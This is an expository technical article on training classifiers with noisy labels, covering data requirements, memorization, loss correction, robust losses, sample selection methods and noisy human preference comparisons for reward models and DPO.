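Suppose a classifier has to learn a weak pattern: 55% of film reviews that contain the word "long" are negative. With clean labels, the share labeled negative is 5 percentage points above 50%. That gap shrinks to 3 points if 20% of the labels are flipped at random, and to 1 point if 40% are. The standard error of the share is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ such reviews, so the gap equals two standard errors at 400 reviews with clean labels, about 1,100 at 20% noise and 10,000 at 40%.

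| Noise rate (two classes) | Examples needed, relative to clean labels | Clean examples that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 8,100 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 100 times | 100 |

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) reaches the same result in a different way. Correcting the loss can make its average under noisy labels equal the clean loss, but the correction divides by $1-2\eta$ and so multiplies the variance by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$.

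*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to many classes and to noise that varies with the input. It defines $\kappa$ as the fraction of the gap between the most probable class and its rivals that remains after the noise is added, and shows that the extra error due to limited data scales as $1/(\kappa\sqrt{n})$. In the worst case, no method that uses only the noisy labels can do much better than one that ignores the noise. For two classes with labels flipped at random at rate $\eta$, $\kappa = 1-2\eta$. For symmetric noise at rate $\tau$ with $c$ classes, $\kappa = 1-\tau c/(c-1)$. With 40% noise, the data requirement therefore rises by a factor of about 3.2 for ten classes, compared with 25 for two, because the errors are spread over nine wrong labels instead of one.

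The two-class rule also helps decide how to spend a labeling budget. If annotators err independently 10% of the time, a majority vote of three errs 2.8% of the time. An example with three labels is worth $(1-0.056)^2 = 0.89$ clean examples, while three new examples with one label each are worth $3 \times 0.64 = 1.92$. New examples are therefore a better use of the budget if they are cheap to find. If there are none left, getting two more labels for each example raises the value of the dataset from 64% to 89% of a clean one.

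### Memorization

These calculations describe a learner that looks for patterns shared by many examples, but a large network can also fit each label individually. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained several networks with their usual settings. One with 1.65 million parameters fitted all the random labels but classified 9.78% of the test images correctly, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but scored 85.75% on the test images. So high training accuracy is not evidence that the labels are right. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of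 random labels.

But networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, and then fell. As it fell, the networks' decision boundaries became more complicated, so a tiny change to an image was more likely to change the predicted class. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorization with little loss of accuracy on real data.

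Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, use the gradient to explain why a network fits correct labels before wrong ones. With the usual loss for classifiers, each example pulls on the network in proportion to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. If 40 of 100 examples from ten classes are mislabeled, and the network starts by giving every class a probability of 0.1, every example pulls with a strength of 0.9. The 60 correctly labeled examples reinforce one another, while the mislabeled ones pull in scattered directions. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95, each correctly labeled example pulls with a strength of only 0.05, or 3 in total. The mislabeled examples each pull with a strength of nearly 1, or about 40 in total, so further training mostly fits the wrong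 labels.

Liu and colleagues proved that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier with nearly as many features as training examples, so it isn't peculiar to deep networks. They also observed it in a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images and later reproduced their wrong labels. In a similar experiment with 20% noise, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) reports that a network had memorized almost all the wrong labels by the 50th pass through the data.

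One sign of memorization is that held-out accuracy peaks and then falls while training accuracy keeps climbing. Another is training accuracy higher than the estimated share of correct labels. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that always predicts the true class agrees with only 60% of them, so a network with 80% training accuracy must have memorized at least half of the wrong labels. Training accuracy also approaches 100% on clean data, but held-out accuracy is less likely to fall there. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping early did not necessarily help on the original CIFAR-10 labels.

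The peak is visible even if the held-out labels have symmetric noise. With ten classes and 40% noise, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 70% appears as a fall in measured accuracy from 54% to 43%. Systematic errors can hide the peak. If most deer are labeled as horses in the held-out set too, a network that learns this mistake will appear to improve. Human errors may also blur the peak, since networks memorize them more easily than synthetic ones.

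### Experiments with massive noise

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) seems to contradict this evidence of damage. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and, for each one, added as many as 100 randomly labeled images. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels is slightly lower than the share of random ones.

| Dataset | Random labels added per clean label | Wrong labels | Network | Test accuracy |
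|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | Convolutional, 4 layers | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | Residual, 101 layers | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | Residual, 18 layers | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

Northcutt and colleagues, by contrast, found that a standard network scored only 27.0% on CIFAR-10 when 70% of the labels were wrong. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. Northcutt and colleagues kept the dataset at its original size, so a 70% noise rate left 15,000 correct labels out of 50,000. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label, and adding ten random labels for each one made their training set eleven times the original size.

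This robustness requires more data as the noise increases. Rolnick and colleagues found that, to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of about 23. This is close to the factor of $(51/11)^2 = 21.5$ that the square rule predicts when the surviving signal $\kappa$ falls from 1/11 to 1/51. They also note that clean labels are always better than the same number of noisy ones.

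The type of noise matters too. Random labels push the network in different directions, and these pushes largely cancel out within a batch, the group of examples that training averages over at each step, so larger batches made the networks more robust. In another MNIST experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong label increasingly common for each class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, as the condition for the best classifier would suggest. The transition matrix that Northcutt and colleagues used can also concentrate errors on particular classes.

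Rolnick and colleagues' design also made memorization difficult. They reused the same images, giving each its correct label once and random labels the other times. A network can't fit several conflicting labels for one image, so the best it can do is learn their frequencies, and the true class is the most frequent. Zhang and colleagues gave each image one label and trained until the networks had fitted them all. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues tested whether the repetition mattered by putting the noisy labels on different images, alongside 2,500 clean ones, and found almost no difference. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this test could not go beyond 23 noisy labels per clean one. They report no such test for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so those results are weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, in which each image has one label.

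### Pretrained models

These experiments trained networks from scratch, but most practitioners now start from a pretrained model that already has useful features. Zhu and colleagues took features from a network trained without labels and fitted only a linear classifier to the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They ignored the noise and still got the best results reported on those datasets at the time. A likely reason is that a linear classifier on fixed features has little capacity to memorize individual images.

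Fine-tuning more of the model gives mixed results. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three language models on deciding whether a review is positive or negative, after flipping some of the training labels at random. The table gives their accuracy on clean test labels:

| Model | Clean training labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
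| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models lost less than 4 points at 20% noise and far more at 40%, where two-class tasks also need much more data. The largest model lost the least at 40%, but individual figures are unreliable. For example, Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and in a question-answering test it scored 52.2 at 30% noise and 73.9 at 40%. On translation, replacing 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences lowered Qwen2's and Llama-2's scores by only about 2 points on a standard quality measure. Unrelated sentences have little in common, so they probably cancel out much as random labels do in a task with many classes.

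Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model that chooses among listed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labeled the 2,818 training examples. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, although a loss of up to 1.7 points is possible. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points at 20% noise and by 8.7 points at 40%. A simple classifier based on word and character frequencies lost about twice as much on the same labels. Pretraining may explain the difference, but the model also made only four passes through the data, which left little time to memorize the wrong labels.

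When Khan and Misri instead changed 20% of the labels to the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. The 2,818 examples were worth about 1,100 clean examples when the errors were random and 455 when they were confusable. The figure for random errors is 39% of the total, close to the 36% that the two-class rule predicts. The match may be partly luck, because most of the questions had more than two options and each noisy result comes from a single run.

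Khan and Misri also examined whether the errors already in their data were worth correcting. They had a second language model, from a different family, label the 1,065 test examples, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the original labels. Interpolating from the noisy runs, they estimated that errors at this rate in the training labels would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points if they were random and 1.3 points if every wrong label was the most confusable option. The second model chose that option in 16 of 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, so the loss probably lies between the two figures. Correcting the labels would therefore improve accuracy little, unless the two language models share errors, which this comparison can't detect.

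## Training a classifier on noisy labels

### Relabeling

Khan and Misri had little to gain from correcting their labels because so few were wrong. Clothing1M is a very different dataset. It has one million pictures from shopping websites in 14 classes, such as shirt, suit and vest, and each label comes from the text around the picture. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, put its noise rate at about 38.5%. Another 50,000 or so training pictures have labels that people checked by hand. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, trained a 50-layer network on each set and on both in turn:

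| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million noisy labels | 68.94% |
| 1 million noisy labels, with a corrected loss | 69.84% |
| 50,000 clean labels | 75.19% |
| 1 million noisy labels with a corrected loss, then 50,000 clean ones | 80.38% |

Under the rule Zhu and colleagues derived, the million noisy labels would be worth about 340,000 clean ones if the errors were spread evenly over the 13 other classes. In practice they were worth fewer than 50,000. The most likely reason for the gap is that many of the errors are systematic, because shops' descriptions are often misleading in the same way, though the training settings also differed between the two runs. Training on the noisy labels first still added five points to what the clean labels achieved alone.

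Relabeling costs money but requires no knowledge of the noise. One new label for each of 50,000 pictures would cost $150, before bonuses and fees, at the rate Wei and colleagues paid for CIFAR-10N, but those workers were wrong about 18% of the time. Specialists cost far more, and new annotators may repeat the old mistakes. Deleting suspect examples without checking them is nearly free, but Song and colleagues warn that this tends to remove correctly labeled examples too.

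### Correcting the loss

Someone who knows the transition matrix can leave the labels alone and correct the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived what is now known as backward correction for two classes. Suppose annotators record a true positive as negative with probability $\rho_+$, and a true negative as positive with probability $\rho_-$. For a given prediction, let $\ell(+)$ and $\ell(-)$ be the ordinary losses against a positive and a negative label. We want corrected losses $\tilde\ell(+)$ and $\tilde\ell(-)$ whose average over the recorded labels equals the ordinary loss against the true label:

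$$(1-\rho_+)\,\tilde\ell(+) + \rho_+\,\tilde\ell(-) = \ell(+), \qquad \rho_-\,\tilde\ell(+) + (1-\rho_-)\,\tilde\ell(-) = \ell(-).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\rho_-$ and the second by $\rho_+$, and then subtracting, eliminates $\tilde\ell(-)$. The same method gives the other corrected loss:

$$\tilde\ell(+) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell(+) - \rho_+\,\ell(-)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \tilde\ell(-) = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell(-) - \rho_-\,\ell(+)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

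For example, suppose both error rates are 0.2 and a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, so it is 0.1 for the true label and 2.3 for the wrong one. The corrected losses are

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 2.3}{0.6} = -0.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.8 \times 2.3 - 0.2 \times 0.1}{0.6} = 3.03.$$

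Annotators record the true label 80% of the time, so the expected corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.63) + 0.2 \times 3.03 = 0.1$, which equals the loss on the clean label. Without the correction, the expected loss would be 0.54.

The correction is therefore unbiased, but it increases the variance. A clean label would give a loss of 0.1 every time. The corrected loss has a standard deviation of 1.46, compared with 0.88 for the uncorrected noisy loss, so estimating its mean with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 21,500 labels. At a noise rate of 0.4, the corrected losses are −4.3 and 6.7. They still average 0.1, but reaching the same precision takes about 290,000 labels.

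Negative losses cause a further problem for networks that can memorize. As the probability a network assigns to a recorded label approaches 1, the subtracted term grows without limit and the corrected loss falls towards minus infinity, even if the label is wrong.

Patrini and colleagues extended backward correction to many classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. They compared it with forward correction, which changes the prediction instead. If the network gives class $i$ the probability $p_i$, the predicted probability that the annotator records label $j$ is $\sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i$, and the loss compares this probability with the recorded label. In the example, the network predicts that the recorded label will be the true one with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The loss is then 0.30 if the recorded label is correct and 1.35 if it is wrong,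 with an average of 0.51 and a standard deviation of only 0.42.

That average is not the clean loss, so forward correction is not unbiased in the same sense, but it still has the right minimum. With enough data, the best predictions, once passed through the matrix, match the frequencies of the recorded labels. If the matrix is invertible, only the true class probabilities produce those frequencies.

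Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on artificial noise, with the true matrix and with one estimated from the noisy labels:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, no added noise | CIFAR-10, 20% even noise | CIFAR-10, 60% noise in five classes | CIFAR-100, 60% noise in every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.1% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true matrix | 90.1% | 83.0% | 74.3% | 36.8% |
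| Forward, true matrix | 91.2% | 87.7% | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 90.8% | 86.9% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 90.5% | 87.9% | 77.6% | 15.9% |

In the CIFAR-10 test with 60% noise, most deer were labeled "horse", most trucks were labeled "automobile", and three other classes had similar errors. The classifier that best fits these labels is right on only half of the images, and training with cross-entropy did little better. More data would not have helped, but forward correction with the true noise matrix recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

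With 20% even noise, backward correction with the true matrix did worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues suspected a numerical problem, such as one in the matrix inversion, because in theory both methods are optimal with unlimited data. That guarantee doesn't rule out high variance as the cause on a dataset of this size, and each result comes from a single run.

The last column shows how badly the method can fail when the matrix is wrong. To estimate the matrix, the method selects the picture with the highest predicted probability for each label and treats it as a true example of that class. In this test, 60% of beavers had the label "dolphin" but only 40% of dolphins did, so the picture selected for "dolphin" was probably a beaver. Patrini and colleagues also mention the small number of images per class as a possible cause. Smaller errors in the matrix do less harm. When Natarajan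 and colleagues shifted the assumed noise rates by 0.1 to 0.4 on six small datasets, accuracy mostly changed little.

Forward correction can lead a network to memorize noisy labels even when it uses the true noise matrix. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, consider two perfectly separable classes with 40% of the labels flipped. A network that knows every true class but can't predict which labels are flipped has an average forward loss of 0.673. A network that memorizes the recorded labels can reach 0.511, so minimizing the loss encourages memorization. They instead minimize the distance between a batch's average loss and a bound $B$, here 0.673. When the loss falls below $B$, the gradient reverses and the network unlearns some of what it has memorized. If the classes are separable, the average noise rate is enough for a rough estimate of $B$. The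 change adds almost no computation and made training significantly more robust in their experiments.

### Robust losses

A robust loss requires neither new labels nor a transition matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if, for every prediction, its values over all $k$ possible labels add up to the same constant $C$. Let $R$ be a classifier's expected loss on clean labels. If annotators make errors at rate $\eta$ and spread them evenly, the expected loss on noisy labels is

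$$(1-\eta)R + \frac{\eta}{k-1}(C-R) \;=\; \frac{\eta C}{k-1} + \Big(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\Big)R.$$

The first term is the same for every classifier. As long as $\eta < (k-1)/k$, the factor in front of $R$ is positive, so the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones.

Mean absolute error is symmetric. If the classifier gives the recorded label probability $p$, the loss is $2-2p$, and the losses for all $k$ possible labels add up to $2k-2$ whatever the prediction. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 gives losses of 0.2 and 1.8, and a prediction of 0.5 gives 1 and 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since its two losses add up to 2.4 for the first prediction and 1.4 for the second. The proof by Ghosh and colleagues has stricter conditions for class-conditional noise. The correct label must be more common than any single wrong one, and some classifier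 must achieve zero loss on the clean labels.

With unlimited data, cross-entropy would also find the right class under even noise, so the practical difference lies in how the two losses train a network. This table shows how strongly one example pulls on the network's score for its recorded label:

| Current probability of the recorded label | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
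| Generalized cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute error (halved) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Once a network has learned the main patterns, it usually gives a wrong label a low probability. Cross-entropy then pulls the network almost as hard as it can towards the wrong label, while mean absolute error hardly pulls at all. But a new network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01, including the correct ones, so a network trained with mean absolute error barely learns from those either. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) measured this effect on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. A network trained with cross-entropy reached 39.92% accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while one trained with mean absolute error never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes.

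Their compromise, generalized cross-entropy, is

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}.$$

The generalized cross-entropy loss is $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the recorded label. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0, and at $q = 1$ it is half the mean absolute error. At $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.01$ has about four times the weight in the gradient that it has at $q = 1$, but only a twenty-fifth of its weight under cross-entropy. A truncated version ignores examples whose $p$ is below a threshold, set to 0.5 in the original experiments. Truncating from the start would exclude almost every example, so the network needs some training first.

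Toner and Storkey showed that generalized cross-entropy is equivalent to a forward correction with a built-in assumption about the annotators. At $q = 0.7$, the assumption is that annotators always label an unmistakable dog correctly, but label a picture with a 90% chance of being a dog as "dog" only 66% of the time. This is plausible because human errors concentrate on ambiguous pictures. However, the assumption treats all classes alike, so the loss can't correct for annotators who mistake deer for horses but not the reverse.

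Researchers have kept looking for noise-resistant losses that train faster. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) attributes the slow training to the symmetry condition, which is too strict for convex losses, the easiest kind to minimize. It instead requires only that the loss favor the most frequent label. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) argues that the resulting losses have many settings to tune and still underfit easily. Other researchers mix a robust loss with cross-entropy, as *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way to make any loss symmetric and reports promising results on both natural and synthetic noise. The theory behind both symmetric and asymmetric losses still assumes that correct labels dominate,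 as *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) notes.

### Selecting and reweighting examples

Another approach is to give some examples more weight than others. For two classes with known error rates, Natarajan and colleagues proved that it is enough to weight examples by their recorded label. If annotators miss 30% of the positives and wrongly mark 10% of the negatives as positive, recorded positives get a weight of 0.6 and recorded negatives 0.4. These weights are easy to compute, but they can't separate correct positive labels from wrong ones. Zhang and Sabuncu describe a method that can do this with the help of a small dataset with clean labels. It gives more weight to examples that push the network in the same direction as the clean dataset does.

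Most selection methods use the loss itself to judge an example. Because networks tend to fit correct labels first, a high loss early in training suggests that the label is wrong. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues published in 2018, trains two networks that differ only in their random starting weights:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example in a batch.
2. Each network picks the examples with the smallest losses. At first it keeps the whole batch, and over the first several passes through the data it gradually lowers the share to one minus the estimated noise rate.
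3. Each network takes a training step on the examples that the other one picked.
4. The procedure repeats with the next batch.

With an estimated noise rate of 20%, each network eventually rejects about 26 of the 128 examples in a batch. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training and requires an estimate of the noise rate. If the estimate is too low, the networks train on more wrong labels, and if it is too high, they discard more correct ones. Even with the right noise rate, they discard some hard but correctly labeled examples, because these also have high losses.

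### Treating suspect examples as unlabeled

A picture with a wrong label is still a useful picture. Semi-supervised learning trains on a mixture of labeled and unlabeled examples, so a method can discard a suspect label and keep the image. DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi published in 2020, works this way, again with two networks:

1. Both networks train on all the recorded labels for a few passes.
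2. One network computes its loss on every training example, and the algorithm fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses. The probability that an example belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability $w$ that its label is correct.
3. Examples with $w$ above a threshold keep their labels, and the rest become unlabeled. The other network trains on this division.
4. For each labeled example, the target is a blend of the recorded label, with weight $w$, and the training network's own prediction. For each unlabeled example, the target is the average prediction of both networks. The algorithm then sharpens both kinds of target, which raises the probability of the leading class.
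5. The algorithm blends random pairs of images and their targets, and the network trains on the results.
6. The networks swap roles, and steps 2 to 5 repeat on every pass.

Suppose a picture has the label "dog", $w$ is 0.8, and the network gives "dog" and "wolf" a probability of 0.5 each. Before sharpening, the target is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "wolf". Co-teaching would either use the label "dog" in full or skip the picture.

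DivideMix needs a threshold and a weight for the unlabeled examples, and the best values depend on the noise, although the method doesn't need the noise rate directly. It also takes more compute than Co-teaching because it makes extra predictions for each image.

Web searches also return some pictures that belong to none of the classes. A search for an aircraft model might return a photograph of its cockpit or a toy, and any label the networks guess for it will be wrong. *Jo-SNC* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares each example with its nearest neighbors to classify it as clean, mislabeled or outside all the classes. For examples in the last group, it uses only negative learning, which trains the network on what a picture does not show.

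### How a model confirms its own mistakes

Both selection and semi-supervised learning use the model's own predictions to assess its training labels. An example has a small loss when its label agrees with the model's prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, the model selects examples whose labels match the mistake.

If annotators label 60 of 100 deer pictures "horse" and 40 "deer", a network that learns these frequencies gives "horse" a probability of 0.6. The loss is then 0.51 for each wrong label and 0.92 for each right one, so a rule that keeps the 60 examples with the smallest losses keeps every wrong label and discards every right one. In the next round, every deer picture in the training set is labeled "horse", and the predicted probability of "horse" approaches 1. DivideMix can make the same error if it treats the 40 correct labels as suspect and replaces them with "horse".

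Using two networks helps if they make different mistakes, because one can then reject an example that the other has wrongly accepted. It doesn't help with the deer, because both networks learn the same majority label. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) also argue in *CA2C* that the protection fades during training, because the networks differ only in their random starting weights and become more alike.

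Sheng and colleagues therefore give their two networks different tasks. After a warm-up on the recorded labels, one network learns from a short list of candidate classes for each image, and the other learns which classes the image does not show. Each network trains on targets taken from the other's predictions. On CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, this exchange helped more when more labels were wrong. It raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.4% with 20% of the labels wrong, and from 28.5% to 35.9% with 80% wrong. But after the warm-up, training no longer uses the recorded labels directly, so if both networks learn the same mistake during the warm-up, there is little to correct it.

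### How the methods compare

Sheng and colleagues also published one of the broadest recent comparisons. Part of it covers web-search images, whose true rate of label noise is unknown. Food-101N, a collection of food photographs from the web, has an estimated noise rate of about 20%.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20% even noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise between similar classes | Web aircraft, birds and cars (average) | Food-101N |
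|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.14% | 27.29% | 61.93% | 84.50% |
| Co-teaching (2018) | 43.73% | 28.35% | 80.39% | 61.91% |
| DivideMix (2020) | 57.76% | 43.75% | 80.38% | 85.88% |
| AGCE, an asymmetric loss (2023) | 59.38% | 43.04% | 81.66% | not given |
| SED, a selection and correction method (2024) | 66.50% | 58.29% | 85.83% | not given |
| CA2C (2025) | 68.64% | 65.59% | 86.43% | 86.83% |

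The gaps between methods are largest on artificial noise. The CIFAR-100 scores are averages over the last ten passes, when memorization has lowered accuracy the most, so standard training would probably have scored higher with early stopping. On Food-101N, the best method scored only 2.3 points above standard training, and Co-teaching scored more than 22 points below it. Sheng and colleagues took most of the results for rival methods from earlier papers, so differences in training settings may explain some of the gaps.

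Li and Zhu concluded in their survey that semi-supervised methods are the strongest. The web results only partly support this, since AGCE, which changes only the loss, scored slightly higher than the semi-supervised DivideMix on aircraft, birds and cars. All the networks in the web tests were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have narrowed the differences between methods.

The two CIFAR-100 columns are weak evidence about human errors because their noise is synthetic. Sheng and colleagues call this dataset "CIFAR100N", but it is not the human-labeled CIFAR-100N of Wei and colleagues. Anyone who plans to use an elaborate method on human labels should first compare it with the simple baseline of Zhu and colleagues, a linear classifier on pretrained features.

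### Hidden knowledge in the tuning

Published results may also overstate how well a method will work on a new dataset. Sheng and colleagues complain that existing methods depend on a known noise rate, a preset threshold or a clean subset, none of which is usually available in practice. *Analysis of the development of modifying loss functions in label-noise environments* (2026), a review of loss functions from 2015 to 2025, criticizes the reliance on idealized noise and clean validation data. Researchers who choose $q$, a threshold or a stopping point by accuracy on clean labels use information that a practitioner with only noisy labels doesn't have.

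Noisy validation data can be good enough. Natarajan and colleagues chose their assumed noise rates by cross-validation on noisy labels, and Patrini and colleagues held out 10% of the noisy training data and evaluated the corrected loss on it. As with early stopping, validating on noisy labels works under even noise but can fail under systematic noise, when accuracy on those labels favors a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistake. The corrected loss avoids this problem only if its matrix of noise rates is correct.

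Another approach is to make methods depend less on outside knowledge. Toner and Storkey's method requires only an average noise rate, and Sun and colleagues set a selection threshold for each class from the data. Sheng and colleagues describe their method as free of prior knowledge because it uses neither a noise rate nor a clean subset. It still has settings to choose, including the number of candidate classes and the weight between two parts of the loss. The values they recommend, 2 and 0.99, gave the highest accuracy on clean test labels for CIFAR-100 with 20% artificial noise.

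A practitioner who has clean validation labels can also train on some of them. On Clothing1M, correcting the loss raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and fine-tuning on 50,000 clean labels then raised it by another 10.5. Clothing1M also has 14,313 clean validation images. A method that uses such a set for tuning should at least beat standard training followed by fine-tuning on the same images.

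## Training on noisy preference comparisons

Clean validation labels are feasible when every example belongs to one of a few known classes. A request for advice on a job offer has no answer key, so developers of language models show people two answers, ask which is better, and record the choice as the label. A flip is a label that reverses the correct choice, although people can also disagree without anyone being wrong.

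### From choices to a training signal

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, explains choices by a hidden score. If $r(x,a)$ is the reward of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

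A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that estimates these scores. With $y_w$ as the recorded winner and $y_l$ as the loser, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average reward, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training.

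Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. The reward gap therefore becomes a margin $m$ that we can compute from the policy itself. If $k(y)=\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$, then

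$$m = \beta\,\log\frac{k(y_w)}{k(y_l)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m).$$

For example, if training has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.14, and the policy implicitly predicts the recorded choice with probability $p = \sigma(m) = 0.53$. Each pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down with a strength proportional to $1-p$. A flipped pair pushes in the wrong direction, and it pushes hardest once the policy has learned to predict the opposite choice, because $p$ is then low.

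### Mistakes, close calls and differences in values

Some recorded choices are wrong. *RE-PO*, a paper on robust preference training, attributes them to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback.

Other disagreements are close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model accounts for. At a reward gap of 1, two annotators who make no mistakes still disagree on 39% of pairs. The agreement formula for class labels would wrongly convert this into a noise rate of 27%. These disagreements are useful because their frequency shows how small the gap is. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%, but this figure is not an error rate because it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones.

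It is hard to tell from a single choice whether it was a mistake or a close call. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that someone who knows the true reward gap $d$, and initially thinks a flip is as likely as not, will misjudge whether the label is flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This bound is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Finding every flip among $n$ comparisons requires gaps on the order of $\log n$, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons.

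Several labels per pair help somewhat. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes a method that assigns weights to three explanations for each recorded choice: correct, flipped or tied. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average weight on "tied" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for pairs on which annotators disagreed, and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small.

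People can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers to medical questions and 40% always prefer detailed ones. With one label per pair and no record of who gave it, the data look the same as if everyone had a mild preference for short answers, with a reward gap of 0.41. A method that treats the 40% as flipped labels would conclude that everyone prefers short answers, because it estimates the true share as $(0.6-0.4)/(1-2\times 0.4) = 1$.

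That correction discards information about how large the minority is and which users want detail, so training doesn't reward the policy for adapting its answers or asking users what they prefer. Recording which annotator made each comparison would preserve this information. An annotator who values detail will tend to choose it again on later questions, which distinguishes the preference from a careless mistake.

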